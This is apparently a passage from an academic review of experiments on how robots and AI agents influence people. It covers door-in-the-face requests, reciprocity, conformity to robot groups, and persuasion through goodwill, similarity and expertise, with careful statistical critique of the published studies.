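In the group of 53 people, 13 accepted the extreme request. Of the 40 who refused it, 9 accepted the small one. In the control group, 25 of 49 accepted the small request. The table compares these results with those for human requesters.

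| Experiment | Accepted the extreme request | Accepted the small request after refusing the extreme one | Accepted either, counting everyone | Control group: accepted the small request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cialdini 1975, first experiment | 0% | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| Cialdini 1975, second experiment | 8% | 45% | 50% | 32% |
| Cialdini 1975, third experiment | 0% | 54% | 54% | 33% |
| Genschow and colleagues | about 14% | 51% | 58% | 38% |
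| Büttner and colleagues (robot) | 25% | 23% | 42% | 51% |

Three of the figures given here for Genschow and colleagues differ from those in Büttner and colleagues, who report 4.63% for the extreme request, 53.54% for either request and 24.68% for the control group. Genschow and colleagues' own table, as quoted by a reader in notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2021), gives 37.9% for the control group. The 4.63%, on which the 53.54% depends, is probably 19 of all 410 people in the study, although only about a third of them heard the extreme request. The published percentages and test result fit groups of 136, 132 and 142 people. If those group sizes are right, 19 of 136 people (14%) accepted the extreme request and 58% accepted either request.

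### How an exclusion rule reversed the result

Before comparing the groups, Cialdini's team and the Cologne team both excluded anyone who accepted the extreme request. This makes sense because the technique depends on a refusal. Büttner and colleagues analysed their data with and without this exclusion.

Without the rule, 42% of the first group accepted one request or the other, against 51% of the control group. This difference is not significant (p = .34), so it gives no evidence of any effect. With the rule, the comparison is 23% against 51%, which is significant (p < .01) and suggests that door-in-the-face backfires when a robot uses it.

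The exclusion biases the comparison because it removes the most willing people from one group and leaves their counterparts in the other. Suppose the extreme request had no influence on anyone's answer to the small one. Chance aside, the first group would then match the other group's 51%, with about 27 of its 53 people willing to give two hours. Thirteen of the 53 agreed to two years, and they would presumably also give two hours. Excluding them would leave 14 willing people among the remaining 40, or 35%. The exclusion alone would therefore produce a gap of 35% against 51%. In fact, 9 of the 40 accepted, so the evidence for a backfire is a difference of five people.

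The same rule did little harm in the human experiments. It excluded nobody in two of Cialdini's three and only two people in the other. The Cologne researchers excluded 19, which made the gain they found look smaller. Including those people raises acceptance in their first group from 51% to 58%, compared with 38% in the control group. Excluding willing people always makes door-in-the-face look weaker, so a team that finds a gain despite the exclusion can be more confident in it, but a team that finds a loss has to check whether the exclusion caused it. Büttner and colleagues checked, and treated the full count as their main result. If they had reported only the analysis that earlier researchers used, the literature would now contain a significant reversal. Choices about whom to count are one reason why experiments on the same theory disagree.

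Counting everyone also has a weakness, because it treats agreeing to two years the same as agreeing to two hours. Many of the pledges probably meant very little, but taken at face value, the 13 people who accepted the extreme request pledged about 2,700 hours in total, while the control group pledged 50.

In the full count, the observed gap is 9.5 percentage points against the technique, with a 95% confidence interval from about 29 points against it to 10 points in its favour. The same count for Cologne gives a gain of about 20 points, which lies outside that interval, so the technique probably did less for this robot than it did for the students in Cologne. We can't tell whether the robot was the reason, because no human made the same requests in Goslar and several other things also differed.

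### Why half the control group said yes

In the Goslar control group, which heard one plain request from a robot, an unusually high 51% accepted, compared with 17% to 38% in the human experiments. The technique had less to add, because it can only win over people who would otherwise have refused.

One likely reason is that the request was more attractive than Cialdini's, which asked students to supervise young delinquents. The robot offered a hike in the Harz Mountains or an evening of cooking German dishes, at a date of the participant's choosing. Büttner and colleagues changed the task because the region has no juvenile detention centre. They also point out that their university has a good local reputation and that some participants had graduated from it. The robot's wording also made agreement easier, since it asked people to say yes if they could imagine helping "in principle".

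The participants were also self-selected. Genschow and colleagues acknowledge that only people who stopped to talk could take part in their study, and that they may be unusually helpful. In Goslar, people had to stop for the experimenters and then agree to talk with a robot.

Several participants told the researchers afterwards that they had said "yes" or "no" arbitrarily, only to test the speech recognition. This was understandable, because the experimenters had described the session as a test of voice interaction. Random answers push the acceptance rate for any request towards 50%, which would raise it for the small request and much more for one that hardly anybody would normally accept. But about half of the group would have had to answer at random to produce all 13 acceptances of the extreme request, so this is probably only part of the explanation. Büttner and colleagues also suggest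 that people may over-trust robots and expect to benefit from whatever a robot proposes.

All of these numbers come from spoken answers, and saying yes takes little effort. According to Medical Xpress (2012), Feeley and colleagues found that door-in-the-face between people works for getting agreement but is far less successful at getting people to hand over the money. Perhaps hardly any of those who said yes to the robot would have turned up to cook, and many who said yes to a student in Cologne might not have either.

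The door-in-the-face technique can also fail for human requesters. UT Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes three experiments with 710 participants, about half of whom heard an extreme request for a good cause before a small one, such as donating $10. After turning down the extreme request, people who tended to think abstractly were less likely to agree to the small one than people who thought concretely. When the researchers made only the small request, a high percentage of both groups agreed. The technique could therefore work poorly on a sample of passers-by because many of them think abstractly, whether a robot or a person is asking.

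Büttner and colleagues planned a second experiment to remove most of these differences. It would take place on a university campus, use Cialdini's exact wording and include a group with a human requester. A hidden operator would steer the robot up to people so that no researcher had to introduce it. Until someone runs such a comparison, the Goslar result is weak evidence that door-in-the-face fails with robots and no evidence that it backfires.

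### Repaying a robot's favour

Door-in-the-face could fail with robots because people feel no obligation to them. Researchers have tested that more directly by having a machine do someone a favour and then ask for one. Büttner and colleagues describe an experiment by B. J. Fogg with 76 people and two computer agents, one of which was more helpful with a task than the other. Each agent then asked for help creating a colour palette, and people who had worked with the more helpful agent were willing to spend more time on it.

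Lee and Liang tested the idea with a robot in 2016, three years before their foot-in-the-door study. According to the website of their laboratory, CIT Lab, the robot helped participants in a trivia game for five minutes, and 60% of those it helped returned the favour by doing boring tasks for 15 minutes. Measuring the effect of the favour requires comparing this figure with the rate among people who got no help.

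Moberg, Downs and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding reciprocity in human–robot interactions through completion of a pregiving favor*, came closer to Dennis Regan's 1971 study, in which a free cola led people to buy more raffle tickets. Pepper did some participants a favour and later asked everyone to buy raffle tickets. Those who had received the favour were more likely to buy. This shows that the direction of the effect transfers, with an action rather than a spoken promise as the outcome. With 72 participants, or about 36 per group if split evenly, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, about two thirds of a standard deviation, so it is weak evidence on whether the favour worked as well as Regan's cola.

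The researchers also recorded the electrical activity of two facial muscles, one used in smiling and one in frowning, to measure how participants felt during the interaction. These recordings could help identify the mechanism. If people who frowned at Pepper returned its favour as readily as people who smiled, that would point to obligation, as Regan's results on liking did. If only those who smiled returned it, the favour may have worked by making them like the robot.

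Eduardo Sandoval and colleagues used games instead of favours, having participants play the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game with both a robot and a human. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate, and each does better by betraying a partner who cooperates. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. According to Büttner and colleagues, participants preferred to cooperate with the human, but reciprocity did not differ significantly between human and robot. Büttner and colleagues take this to suggest that people reciprocate with robots much as they do with people, although a non-significant difference could still be sizeable. The mechanism may also differ, because a player who meets the same partner repeatedly can return cooperation out of self-interest, while someone who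 does 15 minutes of dull work for a robot that helped with trivia has no such reason.

In another study by Sandoval's team, a robot played rock-paper-scissors with participants and asked them for a small favour during the game, offering some of them extra money as a bribe. After the game, it asked everyone for help with a second task, and those it had bribed gave less help. Sandoval's team thought that participants might have taken the bribe for a malfunction, or that the bribe was not very effective. People often react badly to bribes from other people too, so the result does not show that they treat robots differently, only that receiving something from a robot is not enough to make people want to repay it.

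The favour experiments fit poorly with the idea that people feel no obligation to robots, which is why Büttner and colleagues hesitate over it. A concession may differ from a favour, which would reconcile the results. A robot that supplies trivia answers has given the participant something useful. A robot that drops its request from two years to two hours has given up something only if it wanted the two years, and the participants in Goslar had little reason to think that it did. It told them to answer "Yes now" or "No now", much like an automated telephone menu, and then presented the small request as "another possibility". Cialdini's control with two requesters could test this explanation. After people refuse a robot's extreme request, either the same robot or a second one would make the small request. If a robot's concession creates a sense of obligation, the first robot should get more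 acceptances than the second. If people hear the small request as just another option, it should make no difference which robot asks.

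## Group pressure from robots

A group can influence people just by agreeing on an answer. Psychologists call it conformity when people change what they say or do to match others. Conformity differs from compliance because nobody makes a request, and the others may not intend to persuade.

In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, a group of students looked at a line and said aloud, one after another, which of three other lines had the same length. The real participant answered second to last. The others were accomplices, who all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, report that participants in the 1951 experiment went along with the group in 32% of those rounds, and a quarter of them never did. Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, give 37%, citing Asch's 1956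 monograph. People who judged the lines alone were right 99% of the time.

In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming: wanting the group's acceptance (normative influence) and thinking that the others may know better (informational influence). Asch's line-judging task mainly tests normative influence, because the right answer is obvious. His participants conformed less when they wrote their answers privately, and much less when one accomplice disagreed with the group. They conformed more when the lines were closer in length, which made other people's answers more useful as evidence.

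Robots might exert informational influence, which requires only that people think the robots might be right, without exerting normative influence, which requires people to care whether the robots accept them.

### Four robots and two kinds of judgement

Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand ran the first robot version and published it as *A peer pressure experiment* (2014). *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Rácz and colleagues, 2016) describes the method in detail. The two publications share a design and most of their authors, so they are not independent confirmations.

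Participants judged lines and gave the past tense of English verbs after four Nao robots or four human accomplices had answered. On the verbs, the accomplices always chose the regular form, such as "weaved" rather than "wove". To vary how obvious the right answer was, the researchers first tested 107 sets of lines on people working alone. They used the 15 sets that produced the most errors as the ambiguous items and 15 that produced almost none as the clear ones. The people tested alone also served as the baseline, although they pressed keys instead of speaking.

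Participants conformed to the human group on both tasks but not to the robots on either. Conformity was higher on ambiguous items overall, but the robots had no significant influence even on those. Beckner and colleagues had expected participants to imitate the robots somewhat, though less than they imitated people.

### Six robots answering in unison

Masahiro Shiomi and Norihiro Hagita thought that robots might need larger numbers or more obvious unanimity to exert peer pressure. *Do Synchronized Multiple Robots Exert Peer Pressure?* (2016) used six 28 cm table-top humanoids. The lines differed by only 1 to 3 mm, and participants saw them from 180 cm away, so the right answer was hard to see. Each person did the task under three conditions: alone, with the robots answering in turn, and with the robots answering all at once.

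Participants felt more pressure when the robots spoke in unison, although the average rating stayed below the middle of the scale. They also made somewhat more errors than when alone, but the difference was not significant (p = .07). They did not match the robots' wrong answers significantly more often when the robots spoke in unison than when the robots took turns. The review of early experiments described in section 1 counts this experiment as a success for group pressure, which is accurate for the pressure people felt but not for conformity.

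The study had only 20 participants, and the analysis covered the 18 who made at least one error in every condition. Several participants called the synchronised robots cute, and people enjoyed that condition more, so speaking in unison may have made the robots more charming as well as more insistent.

### A card game without a right answer

Salomons and colleagues at Yale argued that the earlier robots had failed because people were sure of the answer and had little reason to trust the robots. They therefore used a game based on the card game Dixit, in which players choose which of six drawings best fits a word such as "irony". No answer is obviously right, though players are told at the end of each round which one counts as correct.

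Thirty adults each played 20 rounds of a game with three snowman-shaped robots 15 cm tall. In each round, every player chose a card and could change it before the final answers appeared. Before deciding whether to change, half the participants saw on a screen how many players had picked each card. In six critical rounds, all three robots picked a plausible card that differed from the participant's. Participants who could see this switched to the robots' card in 29% of critical rounds, compared with 6% for those who could not. The difference is 23 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9 to 38, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

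Most of the evidence points to informational influence. When Salomons and colleagues asked people why they had changed their answers, 69% of those who saw the robots' choices mentioned the robots' intelligence or the strength of numbers, and none mentioned peer pressure. Nobody switched in the one critical round where every participant had picked the same card. Trust also depended on results, as people switched again in the next critical round 55% of the time after a switch that proved right, but only 29% of the time after one that proved wrong. Normative influence may still have played some part, because participants who could see the robots' choices reported feeling more pressure, and those who felt more pressure switched more often.

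The 29% conformity rate that Salomons and colleagues report measures something different from Asch's 37%, although they call the two similar. Asch's participants who conformed gave up an answer they could see was right, whereas a Dixit player who notices that three others chose another card has a sensible reason to reconsider. The Dixit experiment also cannot show whether the votes had a different effect because they came from robots, since no group saw the same votes from people or a plain computer program.

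In *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues then used the game with 63 people to separate the two influences. People switched more often when they had more information about the robots' answers, which suggests informational influence, and when they knew they were alone in their choice, which suggests normative influence. But someone who learns that all three robots disagree also has better grounds for doubt than someone who learns that one does, so the second comparison does not isolate the wish to fit in.

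### Snap, Crackle and Pop

Vollmer and colleagues went back to Asch's original lines, which have obvious answers. At the University of Plymouth, they randomly assigned 60 adults to judge the lines alone, with three human accomplices or with three Nao robots. The robots had different voices and eye colours, and sometimes looked at the participant after answering. The team then ran the same task in a primary school with 43 children aged seven to nine, who judged the lines either alone or with the robots.

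The published percentages and test statistics fit the following counts for the 12 rounds in which the group was wrong.

| Participants | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that matched the group's |
|---|---|---|
| Adults alone | 2 of 240 (1%) | no group |
| Adults with three people | 35 of 240 (15%) | 29 |
| Adults with three robots | 6 of 240 (2.5%) | not reported |
| Children alone | 34 of 252 (13%) | no group |
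| Children with three robots | 65 of 264 (25%) | 48 |

In Vollmer and colleagues' study, adults conformed to people but hardly at all to robots. Even with people, they conformed in only about 12% of rounds, well below Asch's 32%. Vollmer and colleagues note that a review of 133 Asch-type studies found that conformity had declined since the 1950s.

The children made nearly twice as many errors with the robots as without them. They did no worse in the rounds where the robots were right, so the robots were not simply distracting them. The result was widely misreported. Digital Trends, for example, said that 74% of the children gave the same wrong answer as the robots. The 74% is the share of the children's wrong answers that matched the robots', which is about 18% of all their answers in the rounds where the robots were wrong. Some of these matches would have happened by chance. There were two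 wrong lines to choose from, so a child who guessed at random would match the robots in half of the errors. On that assumption, children working alone would have chosen the robots' wrong line about 7% of the time, so the robots raised the rate by roughly 11 percentage points.

The evidence for that influence is weaker than it appears from the reported p = .002. The reported margin of error is about the size it would be if all 516 answers were independent, but each child gave 12 of them. If a few very compliant children produced many of the matching answers, the true uncertainty is larger.

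The study also does not show that children conform more to robots than to other children, because it had no group of child accomplices. Vollmer and colleagues point out that it is hard to get several children to act convincingly. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots, much as participants in obedience studies may defer to the university running the experiment.

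### More robots

Asch found that conformity rose quickly as the majority grew to about three people and changed little after that. *Do the Number of Robots and the Participant's Gender Influence Conformity Effect* (Shiomi and Hagita, 2019) tested whether the same holds for robots. It assigned 54 adults to groups with two, four or six robots and used the same hard-to-see lines as the 2016 study.

People conformed more to six robots than to four (p = .003) or two (p = .020), but conformity did not differ between two and four. One robot always answered after the participant, so participants heard one, three or five wrong answers before giving their own. If robots worked like Asch's accomplices, conformity should rise mostly between one and three wrong answers and change little after that, but here it rose mostly between three and five. It may take more robots than people to have the same influence,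 but with 18 participants per group the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Women also conformed more than men, as in some studies of human groups, and were less confident in their own answers.

This experiment shows that six robots influence people more than four do, but it had no group working alone, so it doesn't show how much six robots influence people compared with none. In the 2016 experiment, people did not make significantly more errors with six robots answering in turn than they did alone (p = .74).

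The effect of the number of robots may also depend on their type. Salomons and colleagues describe a study by Marlena Fraune and colleagues in which people watched videos of single robots and groups of robots. People reacted more negatively to groups of simple iCreate robots than to a single one, but more positively to groups of Naos than to a single Nao.

### Ambiguity, synchrony or age

The table compares five experiments in which all the other group members were robots.

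| Experiment | Task | Was the right answer obvious? | Robots | Compared with | Did people conform to the robots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandstetter and colleagues, 2014 | Lines and verbs | Half the items | 4 | People; alone | No |
| Shiomi and Hagita, 2016 | Lines | No | 6 | Alone; robots in turn or in unison | No |
| Salomons and colleagues, 2018 | Matching cards to words | No | 3 | Same robots, choices hidden | Yes |
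| Vollmer and colleagues, 2018 | Lines | Yes | 3 | People (adults only); alone | Children yes, adults no |
| Shiomi and Hagita, 2019 | Lines | No | 2, 4 or 6 | Different numbers of robots | More with 6 |

Ambiguity is the most popular explanation for the disagreement, but it probably isn't enough by itself. Comparing Salomons and colleagues with Vollmer and colleagues seems to support it, but only Brandstetter's team systematically compared clear and ambiguous items within one experiment, and their robots had no significant influence on either. People also need some reason to think that the robots can answer better than they can. Some of the Yale participants said they had assumed robots would be good at the card game, whereas there is no obvious reason to expect a small robot to have sharp eyesight. The card game was also the more sensitive test, since it recorded each person's answer before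 and after they saw the robots' choices.

Shiomi and Hagita varied synchrony within one experiment. It changed how people felt but did not significantly change how often they conformed. Nobody has varied age within one experiment. Vollmer and colleagues tested adults in a university laboratory and children at school, at different times and with different instructions. They told the adults the research was about vision in humans and robots, and told the children they were taking an eye test.

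The difference between adults and children may also reflect how ambiguous the task was for each group. Adults working alone got about 1% of the critical rounds wrong, while children working alone got 13% wrong, so the same lines were less obvious to the children. Some children may have followed the robots because they were unsure, which would be informational influence. Researchers could test this by giving adults lines that they misjudge, when working alone, as often as the children did. If the adults then followed the robots too, uncertainty would explain more of the difference than age does.

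Two teams tested both human and robot groups, and both found that adults conformed to people but not detectably to robots. This is the clearest result, and it counts against a simple version of the media equation, which predicts that social pressure from machines works automatically. However, all the robots were small, and no experiment has yet repeated the comparison with a group of adult-sized robots.

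### One robot among people

Groups made up entirely of robots are rare outside laboratories. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, argued that a robot is more likely to be in the minority. They used Asch's task, in which the correct answers are obvious, with groups of people that included a robot, and reported that a social robot can induce normative conformity in adults.

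This need not contradict Vollmer and colleagues, because the people in the group also create pressure. The robot might add to that pressure, or it might matter mainly by keeping the group unanimous, since a single dissenter greatly weakens the pressure in a human group. An experiment could separate these effects by having the robot give the right answer while the others give the wrong one. If participants then resisted the group as readily as they do when a human dissents, they would be treating the robot as a full member.

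### Recent tests

*Impact of robot size and number on human-robot persuasion* (2024) reports that 73 people were more receptive to a single robot than to a group. This seems to contradict Shiomi and Hagita's finding about six robots, but trying to persuade someone differs from stating an answer in front of them. In a 2009 study of software agents, Noriyuki Fujiwara and colleagues found that adding one-sided persuaders made people feel more alienated and lowered persuasion rates.

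The other study used AI agents in a text chat instead of robots. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested whether people who watched an agent being persuaded would follow it. One agent urged 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. Some talked with this agent alone. Others were joined by a second agent, Yuu, which had doubts at first and then either was persuaded in the third turn or stayed sceptical.

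Among people who chatted with Yuu beforehand, those who saw it become persuaded changed their attitudes by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale than those who saw it stay sceptical. However, they changed only about 0.27 points more than people who had no companion, and this difference was not significant. Without the preliminary chat, people who saw Yuu become persuaded changed slightly less than those with no companion. A sceptical Yuu significantly reduced attitude change. The strongest finding is therefore that a sceptical companion makes persuasion harder. The evidence that a persuaded companion makes it easier is weaker, and all of it comes from what people said, immediately after the chat, they would like to eat.

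## Expertise, goodwill and social proof in the laboratory and in public

A single robot cannot outnumber anyone, so its influence depends more on how it comes across and what it says. Psychologists who study human persuaders group many of the relevant impressions under source credibility, or how far a listener believes a speaker is worth listening to. In *Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots*, Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) tried to apply findings about human speakers to a robot. In those findings, a credible speaker seems to know the subject (expertise), to be honest (trustworthiness) and to care about the listener (goodwill). Similarity to the listener also helps, although it is unclear whether it makes a speaker more credible or only more likeable. These are all the listener's impressions, so the same speaker can persuade one person and not another. In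 the elaboration likelihood model, such impressions often work by the peripheral route.

Social proof, which section 1 listed as social validation, means pointing to what other people do. In 2008 Noah Goldstein, Robert Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius tested it with signs in hotel bathrooms. About 44% of guests reused their towels when the sign said that most guests did so, compared with 35% when it appealed to environmental concerns. A sign about guests who had stayed in the same room worked even better.

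In the group experiments of section 4, participants saw or heard the others answer, whereas with social proof they have only the speaker's word for what other people do. *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), a study of high-school students and a robot, distinguishes conformity from persuasion by whether the listener perceives an attempt to influence them. By that test, a robot that says most people take a glass of water is trying to persuade, and a listener can notice this and discount the message.

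### Wrist turns for Pepper

Winkle and colleagues deliberately chose a dull task, to favour the peripheral route to persuasion. They asked 92 adults in Bristol, none with wrist problems, to do repeated wrist turns, an exercise for tennis elbow. The robot, Pepper, said it would like them to do their best, so that the request seemed to come from the robot rather than the researcher, who had left the screened-off area. A hidden operator counted the turns, and Pepper gave encouragement at set points up to the fifteenth turn. Participants could stop whenever they liked, and Pepper ended the session at 30 turns.

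Before the exercise, Pepper held one of four short conversations of equal length, each with three questions. The team lost two people's data to technical errors, leaving 90 people.

| Conversation | What Pepper talked about | People | Average wrist turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Facts about itself, transport in Bristol and the summer's weather | 22 | 15.1 |
| Expertise | Physiotherapists had programmed it; facts about tennis elbow | 20 | 19.5 |
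| Goodwill | How the participant felt about the session, the robot and exercise, with sympathetic replies | 28 | 24.9 |
| Similarity | Three questions about exercise preferences, after each of which it claimed to have chosen the same answer | 20 | 25.3 |

Goodwill and similarity each raised the number of turns by about two thirds compared with the control conversation (p < .001 for both). Goodwill added 9.8 turns (95% confidence interval about 5 to 15). Both groups averaged about 25 turns, so many people probably reached the limit of 30, and the true gain may be larger.

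Goodwill and similarity may not fully explain the gain. The control group chatted about traffic and weather, while the other groups talked about exercise, which may have made them more inclined to do it. In the goodwill conversation, Pepper also told people that the exercise was easy. Winkle and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the expertise conversation, but it applies to the other two as well. A better control would have Pepper ask neutral questions about exercise without showing any interest in the answers.

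There is little other evidence to check the result against. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of robots that encourage healthy behaviour. The robot claimed to be like its user in only one of them, the wrist-turning experiment itself, and showed empathy in five.

Kindness may also not be what motivates people. Xu and colleagues mention an experiment on squats in which a robot used taunts such as "Can you even make it?", and conclude that negative strategies can motivate people too. *A persuasive robot to stimulate energy conservation* (Ham and Midden, 2014) reports two experiments with a simulated washing machine, in which a robot's positive or negative social feedback on people's energy use persuaded them more than factual feedback did. Perhaps people make more effort when a robot seems to care about the outcome,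 whether it approves or disapproves.

### Ratings that did not move

Participants rated Pepper before and after the session on credibility scales that psychologists use for human speakers and on a likeability scale common in robot research. If goodwill works through credibility, the goodwill conversation should have raised the ratings, and people who rated Pepper higher should have done more turns. Winkle and colleagues found that ratings after the session did not differ significantly between the four groups, and that none of them correlated significantly with the number of turns. Participants liked Pepper better afterwards, including those who had heard about the traffic.

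The team offers three possible explanations. The scales may not suit a robot, and one participant complained of having to judge whether a machine was honest. The conversation may have worked without participants noticing, or their answers may have reflected the encouragement during the exercise, which was the same for everyone.

For goodwill, the first explanation has direct support. Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when answers to the items on a scale go together, was −0.02 for the goodwill scale and 0.77 to 0.90 for the others. Such a scale could hardly have detected a difference between the groups or predicted anyone's behaviour, so the experiment can't settle whether participants perceived more goodwill. The missing correlations for the other scales are more informative, because a sample of 90 has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, though less than an even chance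 of detecting one of 0.2.

An older experiment found the opposite pattern. In 2006 Rachel Gockley and Maja Matarić varied how engaged a mobile robot appeared while people did arm exercises used in stroke rehabilitation. The robot's behaviour made no significant difference to how much they exercised, but people who rated it as more engaged did exercise more. Seeing the robot as engaged may have led people to exercise more, or people who had worked hard may have concluded that the robot was paying attention.

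Individual participants' ratings can also be inconsistent with their behaviour. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) describes one participant who found the robot not persuasive at all but still followed all three of its suggestions. Section 9 examines this mismatch across the field.

### "Programmed to be genuine"

Research on human persuaders suggests that showing interest in listeners stops working if they think it is fake. Winkle and colleagues therefore asked people in the goodwill and similarity groups how genuine the robot's behaviour had seemed. Half answered "not very" or "not at all", and many others thought it genuine. The answers did not correlate with the number of wrist turns. With about 48 people in the two groups, the team could reliably detect only a fairly strong correlation, so they may have missed a small effect of doubt. Still, many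 people who doubted the robot's sincerity evidently did not comply less because of it.

Interviews with the same participants help explain why. In *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception* (Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2021), one person from the goodwill group knew that Pepper "didn't really care", yet said its question "did kind of feel genuine", and added that people don't always mean it either when they ask how someone is. Another knew that "somebody else programmed it to be genuine" and did not mind, reasoning that whoever wrote the program wanted users to feel cared for. This is close to Clark and Fischer's view that people see makers and owners behind a robot. If so, users may be responding to the programmer's sincerity rather than the robot's.

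Some participants were less forgiving. One in the similarity group said the robot's "pretending to interact with me" felt like a waste of time, though it might help lonely people. Three of 52 people found the friendly behaviour unacceptable. Some objected that Pepper was warm at the start but then failed to correct mistakes in their exercise. Section 7 returns to doubts like these as a case of persuasion knowledge, people's understanding of how others try to influence them.

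Winkle and colleagues then tried to make the robot more honest. They showed 121 online participants three videos of Pepper coaching an actor with arthritis. In one, the robot claimed to be pleased to meet the patient and to share her feelings. In another, it said that it had been programmed, talked about other people's difficulties instead of its own sympathy, and suggested that the patient's therapist would be impressed. The control version made no small talk. This time the ratings differed, with viewers scoring the emotional robot 3.90 out of 5 for goodwill, the franker one 3.72 and the control 3.06. When asked which robot was most motivating, 67 chose the emotional one and 41 the franker one.

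The ratings may have changed because each viewer saw all three versions and could compare them, while each laboratory participant met only one. Winkle and colleagues use the ratings as a proxy for effectiveness, arguing that credibility and persuasion go together among humans. That argument is weak here, because the two did not go together for Pepper in their own laboratory experiment. It is still unknown whether the franker robot would get people to do as many wrist turns.

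### Claiming expertise and sounding expert

The expertise conversation added 4.4 wrist turns to the control group's 15.1, but the difference was not significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +10, so expertise may have had no effect or as large an effect as goodwill. Participants also rated Pepper's expertise at an average of 4.0 out of 5 before it spoke. Winkle and colleagues suggest that people expect robots to be full of information, or that the researchers made the robot seem credible by introducing it. Either way, saying that physiotherapists had programmed it added little to what people already assumed.

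Robots that sounded like experts were more persuasive in an earlier experiment, which Sean Andrist, Erin Spannan and Bilge Mutlu published in 2013. Participants planned a tour of a fictional city using suggestions from two robots. The researchers varied how many facts the robots gave about each landmark and whether they spoke like experts, using cues such as metaphors and fluent delivery. Participants chose more of the landmarks described with these cues, even when the robot already gave plenty of facts.

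One experiment expressed expertise as a credential and the other as a way of speaking, but the difference between their tasks may matter more. Participants judging a fictional city had only the robot's description to go on, whereas they needed no expert to tell them how many times to turn a wrist. Under Petty and Cacioppo's model, skilful descriptions could also work as better arguments, in which case the result would not show an effect of the robot's credibility.

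Hashemian, Paiva and colleagues (2019), in *Social Power in Human-Robot Interaction*, compared expertise with reward, two of the sources of power over others in a theory by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven. Each of 51 participants sat at a table with two identical-looking robot heads promoting different coffee capsules. One robot described the qualities of its coffee and the other told jokes, which the researchers counted as a social reward. The robots had different voices, so the researchers swapped their roles to keep a pleasant voice from favouring one strategy. Participants then chose from three closed boxes, one for each robot and an unlabelled one in the middle.

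People saw the two robots differently in warmth and competence but were persuaded by them to a similar degree. Still, 51 choices are too few to conclude that both strategies are equally good. Even if participants had split almost evenly between the two robots, the 95% confidence interval for the expert's share would run from about 36% to 64%. The unlabelled box is also a poor baseline. Hashemian and colleagues reasoned that each box would get a third of the choices without persuasion, but people may avoid a box that nobody has recommended, whatever strategy the robots use. A warm robot and a competent one can apparently get similar results by different means, which an average over all participants would hide.

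### One request, several laboratories

Rosalyn Langedijk and Kerstin Fischer, of the University of Southern Denmark, have spent several years studying how robots can get people to drink water. They had care homes in mind, where many residents don't feel thirsty and need reminding (section 8 deals with advice to older adults). Drinking is also an outcome that researchers can measure without asking anyone's opinion of the robot.

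In a laboratory study published in 2022, a robot gave health advice to students and university staff. One version only gave advice, a second also referred to something from earlier in the conversation, and a third showed empathy. People drank significantly more with either addition than with advice alone. This fits the wrist-turning result, since both suggest that the robot is interested in the listener.

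Langedijk and Fischer (2025), in *Appeals to Expertise Make Robots Persuasive in Human-Robot Healthcare Interaction*, tested professional care workers in a laboratory. The robot either referred to research or appealed to the workers' own expertise, and the researchers measured how much water the workers then drank. Both messages had some influence, but only the appeal to the workers' expertise had a significant effect. Source credibility doesn't explain this well, because the robot credited the listener with expertise, not itself. Consistency might, since someone addressed as an expert on dehydration may feel awkward about leaving the glass full. Similarity and flattery are other possible explanations.

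### The same messages among concert-goers

The team took SMOOTH, the robot Beth toasted in section 1, into public places. *The SMOOTH-Robot* (Krüger, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) describes a tray for up to 30 cups, with sensors that detect when somebody has taken one so that the robot can stop offering. *Studying Drink-Serving Service Robots in the Real World* (Langedijk, Odabasi and colleagues, 2020) reports roughly two hundred interactions in a university canteen and the lobby of a concert hall. A hidden operator steered the robot, and its dialogue was scripted.

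The robot's lines included an appeal to science, "Research shows that it is important to drink enough water during the day", and a social proof message that most men or most women do take something to drink. Naming the listener's own sex follows the same logic as the hotel sign about guests in the same room. In 2023 Langedijk and Fischer reported that such messages did not necessarily persuade people when a serving robot drove around a public space offering water, even if they had succeeded in the laboratory.

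The public studies with SMOOTH give reason for caution, but they can't show how many people would have taken water with no message, because Xu and colleagues list them among eight that observed a robot's effects without a comparison group. In the lobby, the operator also chose lines as each encounter unfolded, and may have picked different ones for different kinds of people. The sample was small too. If the team had split two hundred interactions evenly between two messages, it could reliably have detected a difference between 50% and 70% of people taking water, but detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would take about 390 people per message.

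The laboratory evidence for these messages was also mixed. Among the care workers, the reference to research was the weaker message. The additions that worked in the 2022 study, empathy and references to earlier conversation, require a longer conversation than a stranger on the way to a concert is likely to have with a robot. The choice of messages may therefore explain part of the gap between laboratory and field results.

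Langedijk and Fischer attribute the difference to the setting, when the message came in the encounter, and how much people treated the encounter as social.

The setting affects whether people want water. Laboratory participants have agreed to take part and usually sit with a glass in front of them. In a lobby, some people already have a drink and others are looking for their seats. Langedijk and colleagues add that the robot was hard to understand in a noisy room, so some of its arguments may have gone unheard.

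*Autonomous Social Distancing in Urban Environments using a Quadruped Robot* (2020) describes a four-legged robot that asked people on a campus and in a park to keep their distance during the Covid-19 pandemic. About half of them did so. Most of those who ignored it objected to the message, telling the researchers that the pandemic was not severe. Others walked away because the robot did not seem friendly enough, which is a complaint about its goodwill.

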